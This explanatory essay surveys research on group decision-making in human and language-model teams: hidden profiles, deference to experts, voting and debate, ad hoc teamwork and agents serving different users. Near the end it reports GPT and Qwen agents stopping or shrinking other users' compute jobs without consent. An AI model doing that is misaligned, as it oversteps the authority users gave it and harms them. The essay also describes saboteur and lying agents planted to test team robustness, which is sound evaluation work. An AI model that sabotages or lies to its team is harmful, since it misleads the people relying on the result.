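Suppose three managers have to choose between two suppliers, X and Y. There are four reasons to choose X and seven equally good reasons to choose Y, but no manager knows all of them:

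| Manager | Reasons for X | Reasons for Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | X |
| Omar | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 5 | X |
| Petra | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6, 7 | X |
| All three together | 4 reasons | 7 reasons | Y |

The three managers would vote unanimously for X, although Y is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The managers could discover their mistake without sharing everything they know. If each mentioned just one reason that neither of the others knew, all three would know five reasons for Y and four for X.

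The example is adapted from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which gives two reasons why the managers would probably fail. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all three managers know has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. With six managers, the chance rises to 88% for a fact they all know but stays at 30% for a fact that only one knows.

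To test this, Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each student read only two of A's eight good points, with a different two for each member, 18% of 38 groups chose A. The students knew that their teammates might have different information. Discussion mostly strengthened the views they had started with. In one version, 61% of students preferred candidate B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. The seven of those 38 groups that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

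Many later experiments gave similar results. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when not every member had all the facts. Lack of motivation doesn't seem to be the main cause. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members all wanted the same things from the choice and had a financial incentive to get it right, but the groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

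### When groups of people recover

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, concluded from more than 25 years of this research that groups need to discuss the facts more intensively and with less bias. Disagreement at the start helps with both. When groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline, 7% of the groups found the best candidate if all members had initially favoured the same wrong one, 26% if members had favoured different wrong ones, and 62% if one member had favoured the best candidate. Groups that initially disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed.

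A program that forms groups could use this by asking people privately what they would choose, then grouping those who disagree. The relevant gain is from 7% to 26%, because the program would have to form groups without information about who is right. That gain is based on only 74 groups and was barely statistically significant.

Appointing someone to argue against the group's favoured option is less reliable. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

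How well a group pools its knowledge also depends on whether members already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups solve a murder mystery. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two people who knew each other did best when members held different clues. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information. An employer who brings in specialists from several departments may therefore want to include some who already know each other. Telling a group that its problem has a definite answer may also help, since *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups that believe this may overlook fewer unshared facts.

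Human groups can fail even when members share all their facts, because people judge new facts partly by whether they fit their existing preference. Experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail for this reason alone.

### Language models with unshared facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four agents have to choose where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold the facts that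 rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups made the right choice 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 23% | 73% |

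GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts but worse at assembling it. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026, in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5, the best of the models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the others did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the weaker models could reason well enough to choose correctly, and even Mythos 5 did worse when its agents had to share the facts by talking.

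Li and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how the agents communicated on 18 of their tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24% | 71% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, whereas people often stick to their first preference. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information worked less well, because they still decided for themselves what to mention. It raised their score on three tasks from 23% to 47%.

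In the exchange-then-decide procedure, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The procedure probably benefited from the short tasks. An agent in the emergency example has only eight facts, one of which is unshared, so a few messages can cover most of them. An agent that has read a thousand pages would have to guess which facts its teammates lack.

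Adding a dissenter helped some models and harmed others. Telling one agent in a group of four to argue against the rest raised accuracy from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1, but lowered it from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Teams that know who the expert is

In a hidden profile, every member has knowledge to contribute. In other cases, one member already has the knowledge needed, and the others mostly need to defer to that member. Pappu and colleagues tested whether agents do this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Teams of four agents answered privately, announced their answers, discussed them for four rounds and then answered privately again. The team's result was the majority vote on these final answers.

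Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the members imagine that they have crash-landed on the Moon or that their yacht has caught fire at sea, and they rank 15 items by how much each would help them survive. The third was a hidden profile with four candidates for student body president to rank. One agent, the expert, received specialists' explanations of how useful each survival item is, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The error is the total number of places by which a ranking differs from the correct one:

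| Task | Expert alone | Team that didn't know who the expert was | Team that knew | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion alone didn't cause the errors. The improvement from naming the expert shows how much a team loses by failing to identify the right member, and the error that remains shows how much it loses by failing to use that member. On the two survival tasks, nearly all of the loss came from failing to use a known expert. On the presidential task, naming the expert removed over two-fifths of the shortfall, so identification mattered there as well. A random ranking of four candidates has an average error of 5, so teams that weren't told who the expert was did worse than chance.

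Human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is, but these agents didn't, even though they were instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason and avoid averaging. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but still proposed moving the heater to eighth place as a compromise.

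A language model classified such moves in 30 conversations per task, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In the Moon and presidential tasks, teams fell further behind their expert when the other members proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and when the expert conceded more (0.58 and 0.61). Teams that deferred more did better. The sea task showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

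These correlations can't show that compromise caused the losses, since an expert who argues badly might invite compromise and also rank badly. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. A program searched for wording that would make the teams defer, and the best version told the agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. The average error on the Moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. But when a team is told to copy its expert, the other three agents serve almost no purpose.

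Teams of eight also fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four did. Pappu and colleagues suggest that having more members creates more pressure to compromise. Voting may also explain part of the gap, because each team had only one expert, whose share of the votes fell from a half in teams of two to an eighth in teams of eight. Adding experts as teams grow would separate the two explanations.

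### What the losses on benchmarks measure

Pappu and colleagues then gave teams of different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The "expert" changed from question to question, since a weaker model sometimes knows what a stronger one doesn't:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Best member | Discussion with the expert named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
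| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's reported losses of 6.3% to 41.1% compare the team's score (second column) with coverage, not with the best member's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team's 28% is 41.1% below the coverage of 47.5%, but only one point below the best member's 29%. The team therefore nearly achieved strong synergy, which requires only matching the best member. The same is true of every benchmark except MATH-500, where the gap was 10.5 points. The other gaps are at most 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 questions.

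Teams that knew who the expert was beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. A user couldn't reproduce this result, because the researchers used the answer key to pick the expert, naming a member who had answered correctly whenever there was one. A team that always copied the named agent would have reached coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. The actual teams fell short of that by 2 to 12 points. They still used the expert too little, but the loss was much smaller than 41%.

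The models were also old. The agents in the survival and presidential tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. One member of the mathematics team was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest model in any team, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. Mythos 5's result on hidden profiles suggests that newer models may be better at recognising when a teammate knows something important. But that test measured whether agents share and accept new facts, and a model could do this well and still compromise with an expert instead of deferring. Training or better procedures may also help, since some teams have beaten their best member after learning how to organise their discussions.

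### Saboteurs and liars

Compromise can also protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking of the survival items and told it to sabotage the result. The teams did only slightly worse than usual, probably because the other agents compromised with the saboteur just as they had with the expert. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, and the saboteur had no special standing in the team. A saboteur that the team believed to be its expert would be more dangerous, because a team told to copy its expert exactly would adopt the saboteur's ranking.

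The same problem arises when a lone member disagrees with the rest. Suppose following a dissenter gains the group G if the dissenter is right and costs it L if the dissenter is wrong or lying. If q is the chance that the dissenter is right, following is worthwhile when

q > L / (G + L)

If a bad decision would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good, the group should follow only dissenters who are more than 75% likely to be right. A group that was more trusting in general would solve more hidden profiles but also believe more liars.

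Anthropic tested how well agents detect a liar. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. The listener had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

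Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies: trusting every scout and averaging their reports, or ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. When the liar lied often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The second policy works only when several scouts can see the same thing. In a hidden profile, only one member has the decisive fact, so the others can't check it or tell an honest specialist from a liar. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting across the board would fix one of these problems by worsening the other. It points out that people adjust their trust to the situation. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

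Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both at once. A designer can also make the problem easier by giving every important source to two agents, which costs more but makes facts easier to check. If that is too expensive, the group can ask a lone dissenter for evidence, such as the source document, before deciding whether to believe the claim.

### Voting, debate and private answers

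A group can decide by majority vote instead of discussion. Voting takes little effort and works well when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes, but it works badly when one member is much better than the others. For example, if an expert is right 90% of the time, two teammates are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

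**Weighted voting** can correct this. If the members' errors are independent, the best weight for a member who is right with probability p is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the expert's vote counts for 2.2 and each teammate's for 0.41. Six such teammates would all have to agree to outvote the expert, so the team of three always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time.

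It is hard to estimate p. A language model can output a confidence level, but it may be too high. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by confidence worked slightly better than the alternatives, if the system first corrected the confidence levels to match how often the model is right. The weights could also come from a record of past results on similar questions.

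Weighting members' votes cannot solve a hidden profile in which everyone starts out wrong. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each therefore leans towards "guilty", and any weighting of their votes gives that verdict, even though together they know three reasons to acquit and only two to convict.

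Debate might bring out such facts, because agents read one another's answers and can revise their own before voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debate with an immediate vote on the first answers and found that the vote accounted for nearly all the gain. Debate improves on the vote only if agents switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than from right to wrong.

Debate added considerably more in the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied. Averaged over the five benchmarks, an immediate vote scored 55.0%, debate 62.2% and the best member 63.8%. The members of these teams differed widely in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best member scored 29% and the others between 12.5% and 15%. The weaker members could easily outvote the best one, but debate let them read its answers and change their own. A user who knew which member was best would have done slightly better by asking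 it alone, using a fraction of the computation.

The best way for a group to decide also depends on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared having agents vote with having them discuss until they reached consensus. Voting did better by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, and consensus did better by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

**Private answers before discussion** keep members' opinions independent, which a vote needs, and show whether the members disagree. They don't make a team defer to its expert, since all of Pappu and colleagues' teams began this way. In a hidden profile, announcing the answers can do harm. Ines, Omar and Petra would learn that all three prefer X and might see no reason to keep talking. They would do better to list every reason they know for either supplier and compare lists before anyone states a preference.

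## Working with partners one has never met

Agreeing on a joint commitment or a shared plan takes time, which a team sometimes doesn't have. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a park. The strangers who run to help all have the same goal, but they don't know who has a phone, who knows first aid or who can run fast, and they may not share a language.

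Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that could cooperate well with capable teammates it had never met, a setting they called an ad hoc team. The designer controls only that one agent. The others may be old programs that nobody can change or robots from other companies, and some may not be aware that they are in a team.

### Trying an agent in many teams

To find out which of two agents is the better ad hoc teammate, Stone and colleagues proposed the following test:

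1. Pick a task at random, and draw a team that can do it from a pool of possible teammates.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score. Then do the same with the second agent.
4. Repeat this with many tasks and teams, and add up each agent's scores.

Since the original team could do the task, a low score suggests that the newcomer fits in badly. The difference between the two totals also equals the difference between the agents' marginal contributions to these teams. The result holds only for the pool of teammates tested, so an agent that does well among cautious teammates may fail among reckless ones.

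A good teammate sometimes has to accept a worse result now to help a partner later. Stone and colleagues describe an expert and a learner who take turns choosing among slot machines. The learner always picks the machine with the best average so far, and the expert can't talk to it or reprogram it. Suppose machine A always pays 10, B pays 0 or 16 with equal chance, and C always pays 5. Only the expert can use A. The learner has seen B played only once, when it paid 0, so it will keep choosing C.

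With two rounds left, the expert could use A twice, for a joint total of 30. Trying B first raises the expected total to 31, because there is a 50% chance that B yields 16 and the learner switches to it. This holds even though B yields the expert less than A on average. With only one round left, the expected gain from showing B to the learner doesn't make up for the expert's lower yield.

Stone and colleagues also suggested pick-up games at RoboCup, the robot football competition, with players from different laboratories on the same team. A robot whose team had no goalkeeper should notice and take that role. RoboCup introduced such games in 2013 as the drop-in player challenge. In the simulated leagues, a player's score was the average goal difference of the teams it played in. One player has little influence on the result of a game, so it takes many games to tell whether a player is a good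 teammate or was just lucky.

### Guessing what kind of partner it is

Learning a stranger's behaviour from scratch usually takes too long. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a shortcut called the type-based method. The agent starts with a list of types, each a complete rule for how a partner might act. It watches the partner, raises the probability of the types that predicted the partner's actions well, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

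Suppose a robot footballer considers two types of partner. An attacker runs forward 80% of the time when the team wins the ball, and a defender 20% of the time. The robot thinks both equally likely, and then sees the partner run forward twice:

P(attacker) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 94%

How soon the robot should act on this depends on the payoffs. Suppose staying back is worth 5 points with an attacker and 1 with a defender, while going forward is worth 2 with an attacker and 8 with a defender. At even odds, the robot should go forward, for an expected 5 points against 3 for staying back. After the partner runs forward once, the probability that it is an attacker is 80%, and the robot should stay back, for an expected 4.2 points against 3.2. For longer tasks, *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*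 (2015) gives a version of the rule that also counts expected future payoffs.

The method can go badly wrong when the partner fits none of the types. If the partner runs forward half the time at random, neither type describes it, yet the robot usually becomes confident in one of them. This happens because each forward run multiplies the odds of "attacker" by four, each run back divides them by four, and the two kinds of run are rarely equal in number. After 100 actions, there is a 92% chance that the robot is at least 94% sure of one type.

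This happens because the update compares the types only with one another. The robot also needs to check whether the leading type fits what the partner did. An attacker should run forward about 16 times in 20, give or take 2, so a partner that did so only 10 times is almost certainly not an attacker. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test of this kind that runs during the interaction. They also worked out when an agent can complete its task despite having the wrong types. For example, a partner that runs forward 70% of the time matches none of the robot's types, but the robot should probably treat it as an attacker.

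A partner can also change type. If the partner runs forward 20 times and then becomes a defender, the robot needs to see it run back 20 times before considering the two types equally likely again. An agent can avoid this delay by giving recent actions more weight, but chance will then mislead it more easily.

### Acting on the guess

Language-model agents may guess correctly what a partner is doing and still carry on with a plan that no longer fits. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a game based on Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen. The agent uses its partner's recent moves to estimate the probability of each job the partner might be doing, such as chopping or washing up. If this estimate has been confident and stable, and the partner then makes a move that is very unlikely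 under it, the agent interrupts its own job and asks the language model for a new plan.

In an open kitchen, this new agent identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, about as often as an earlier language-model agent (78%). But even when it was right, the earlier agent chose or continued an unhelpful job in 41% of its decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. With partners that preferred plating and washing up, the new agent scored 1,533 points and the earlier one 732. Replanning every ten steps scored about as well (1,490) but required 43 new plans per game instead of two.

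In seven of the nine settings, the agent scored lower than at least one of two agents trained specially for the game. In kitchens where neither cook can finish a dish alone, the language-model agents scored almost nothing. They ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so a current model might plan better, but it would still be limited to the list of jobs the researchers wrote.

### Learning from earlier teammates

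An agent can build its list of types from experience. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) presents PLASTIC, a method with two forms. PLASTIC–Model learns to predict how each earlier team behaved, then uses these predictions to plan its moves with a new team. PLASTIC–Policy learns a complete way of playing with each earlier team, and with a new team it uses the one it learned with the most similar earlier team. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone) introduced PLASTIC–Policy for complicated settings such as football.

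Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a chase on a grid and seven in simulated football. Independent developers had written the teams without trying to make them similar, but PLASTIC still adapted quickly by using similarities between them. This is encouraging, though programs written for the same task probably resemble one another more than strangers in general do. PLASTIC also assumes prior knowledge of how the environment works.

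Guessing strangers' types gets harder as the team grows. Four teammates who could each be one of five types make 625 combinations. If each acts independently, the agent can track them separately, with only 20 probabilities. When a teammate leaves, the agent can drop that teammate's five probabilities and start afresh with the replacement. Tracking teammates separately fails if they are also adapting to one another.

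*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that many methods assume the number and types of teammates stay the same throughout a task. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) cites work that relaxes this assumption with graph neural networks, which can handle teams of different sizes because they treat each agent as a point in a network. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) considers teammates who arrive at different times.

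### Why practising with copies fails

Programs often learn cooperative games through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show why agents trained this way can be unable to play with anyone else. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

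Two copies that train together can learn that "on" means cat, and score 10 every time. Another pair can just as easily learn that "on" means dog. If Alice comes from one pair and Bob from the other, they lose 10 points. When separately trained players are paired at random, they agree on what the light means half the time, so they average 0. Strangers would do better to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

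**Other-play** trains agents to avoid such arbitrary conventions. It randomly swaps labels that make no difference to the game, so one copy may see "on" where the other sees "off". Signalling then averages 0 in training too, and the copies learn to remove the wall. The designer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. This is easy here but often isn't in a larger game.

Another approach is to train an agent with **varied partners**, such as agents from separate training runs and with different skill levels. Some agents trained this way have worked better with people in video games than agents trained by self-play or by imitating people. But nobody knows how to build a set of partners that includes every kind of partner an agent might meet.

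*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for these methods in Overcooked V2, a version of the kitchen game designed to test cooperation with strangers. Averaged over its six kitchens, self-play agents scored 171 with their own copies and −17 with agents from another run of the same training. Other-play agents averaged 142 and 15, and agents trained with one method that uses varied partners averaged 58 and 16. The drop was smaller for this last method mainly because its agents scored lower with their own copies.

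### Programs written for strangers

Chirra and colleagues then tried a different approach, giving a language model the rules and two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written programs. The model could test its program only against copies of itself and took no part in the actual games.

The results were much better. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 179 with copies of themselves and 170 with programs from other runs, and those written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 185 and 175. Programs written by different models also worked together better than agents from different training runs of any earlier method. The models may have learned something about the game from their training data, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also did well in two new ones.

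In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25:

| Player | With its own copy | With one from another run | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows a set of human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
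| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

In the second row, added randomness made agents from separate runs of the same method almost perfectly compatible, but with bots trained on human games, they did worse than agents trained by ordinary self-play. Testing a method's agents only with each other therefore doesn't show whether they can work with other partners.

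Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game with strangers. When Claude Fable 5.1 received a description of one set of conventions, its programs did much better with the bot that follows those conventions, but slightly worse with the other bots. The players in the last row learned through self-play, with training that also pushed them towards the moves of a program that followed the conventions, and they did best with both kinds of bot.

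None of these players was paired with a person, and Chirra and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of safe or effective cooperation with people in the real world. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, independently written programs scored up to 6.9 together, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. This doesn't show how well a person and a program would play together.

Language models do much worse in the game with the cat and the dog. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided it meant dog. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy didn't help them settle on a convention, and it made GPT-5.2 remove the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%.

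Newer models are not consistently better at this. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Yet the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Overcooked cooperated well, averaging 159 with programs from other runs. One likely reason is that a cook who gets in a partner's way can adjust and try again, whereas Alice has one chance and no feedback. The model also had two hours to improve its Overcooked programs.

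Hayler and colleagues found that a short written principle telling agents to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed could help. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. However, in games that gave partners time to develop a convention, the same principle made them repeatedly choose the safe option instead.

### The collaboration gap

Most language-model agents can talk to a new partner, which ought to make it easier to settle on conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked. Their score was the share of the shortest route they had covered, so a pair that stopped two steps from the end of an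 eight-step route scored 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues also gave each model both half-maps and had it solve the maze alone. Most could, but nearly all did significantly worse when working with a copy of themselves. The researchers call this drop the collaboration gap. Since the lone model had to combine the same two maps, the gap measures the difficulty of working with a partner rather than of piecing the maze together.

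Many failures began with how the agents described the maze. In one conversation, an agent gave each position as row then column, and its partner read it as column then row. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same either way. OpenAI's o3 avoided such problems by defining its coordinates, naming the starting point and asking for the missing squares in its first message. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but not how it would refer to positions.

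When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. The second speaker tended to copy the first one's style, so o3 planned less carefully after a vague opening. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results when a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then replaced o3. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so its message couldn't have revealed the solution. The longer two weak models had been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. If a user can afford a strong model for only part of a conversation, it should probably go first.

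Working with a different model added further problems. A strong model usually did worse with a weaker partner than with a copy of itself, even though it could veto bad moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Pairs of identical models also disagreed less, although disagreement can be useful. Grok 3 Mini kept its results high with weaker partners partly by challenging their mistakes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between mixed and identical pairs may be smaller now.

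### Mixed teams in a longer game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test called Alem. Three agents explore, mine, build and fight in a world that changes with each game. Some tasks need two or three agents to act at the same time, and others need one agent to finish what another started. Alem scores these joint tasks separately from ordinary progress.

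In teams of identical models, the 13 models tested averaged about 6% of the maximum total score. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the points for joint tasks, close to the 18.9% that three of the researchers earned in a single session. GPT-5.4 had the second-best score among the models for ordinary progress but earned only 4.2% on joint tasks, so a model's ability to play the game poorly predicted how well it cooperated. When Gemini's agents couldn't send messages, their score on joint tasks fell to 5.3%.

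Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that each combined three different models. On joint tasks, all six scored lower than the average their three models achieved when each worked with copies of itself, by 3.3 percentage points overall. The mixed teams therefore failed even the easy test of weak synergy on joint tasks, though five of them scored slightly higher on ordinary progress.

One mixed team did better when its members swapped roles. It scored 5.0% on joint tasks with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, though both scores were below the 11.9% that the three models averaged when each worked with copies of itself. Anyone trying out a mixed team should therefore test more than one division of roles before rejecting its members.

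## Groups whose members serve different people

Robot footballers from different laboratories share a goal when they play on the same team. But many agents will encounter agents that work for other people. For example, several researchers' agents may draw on one computing budget, or several patients' agents may try to book the same appointment. Each agent can act sensibly for its own user while the group gets a poor result. Researchers usually call such groups teams, although nobody has given the members a shared goal.

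When members serve different people, the group no longer has a single value function, because each user has their own idea of a good result, and someone has to decide how much each user's wishes count. The members also lose the reason that a joint commitment gave them to pass on bad news or help with one another's work, and an agent may gain by exaggerating its user's needs. In principle, a user who gives way could be paid for it, as members of a coalition are, but colleagues who share a dinner order rarely pay each other for concessions.

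### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups of this kind with a single agent that serves all the users. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

- **Research budget** (25 scenarios): 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight, and the jobs need more tokens than their shared budget allows.
- **Merge queue** (3 scenarios): four programmers each want to add a correction to a shared program before a deadline, but there isn't enough time on the test machines to check all four.
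- **Clinic** (24 scenarios): urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another time.
- **Group orders** (25 scenarios): 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One of them has a particular request, such as paying more than an equal share so that the others pay less.

They ran most scenarios 20 times under each arrangement. A coordinator received every user's request. In a communicating team, each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, while in a silent team they couldn't. The table gives average scores for two of the five models:

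| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, communicating team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged corrections, as a share of the optimum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with moved patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
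| Group orders | Runs that honoured the request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator did better in all four. Silent teams almost completely failed with the research budget, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and rarely honoured the request in group orders.

All the scenarios except the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each of its 74 scenarios once with a communicating team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few researchers will be able to repeat the experiments.

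### How a shared budget goes to waste

In one scenario, Nadia needs 40 test results for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor needs ten experiments for a paper, Omar has some routine checks, and Rosa has a large job that can wait until Friday. Together, their jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they run side by side until the budget runs out, leaving each about a third finished. Someone has to stop some of the jobs early so that others can finish.

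A coordinator knows from the start that Rosa can wait, but in a team, Rosa's agent has to volunteer this or another agent has to ask. Often neither happened. The share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Paliskara and colleagues link the lower scores of larger teams to this inactivity, to when the agents began to act, and above all to tokens used on jobs that never finished. Doing nothing may have looked sensible to an individual agent, since its user's jobs kept running in the meantime.

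GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the budget required stopping jobs. Users whose work was cancelled by a stranger's agent would probably judge those runs less favorably.

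The total also doesn't show who benefited. To measure that, the researchers used the Jain index:

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n × Σxᵢ²)

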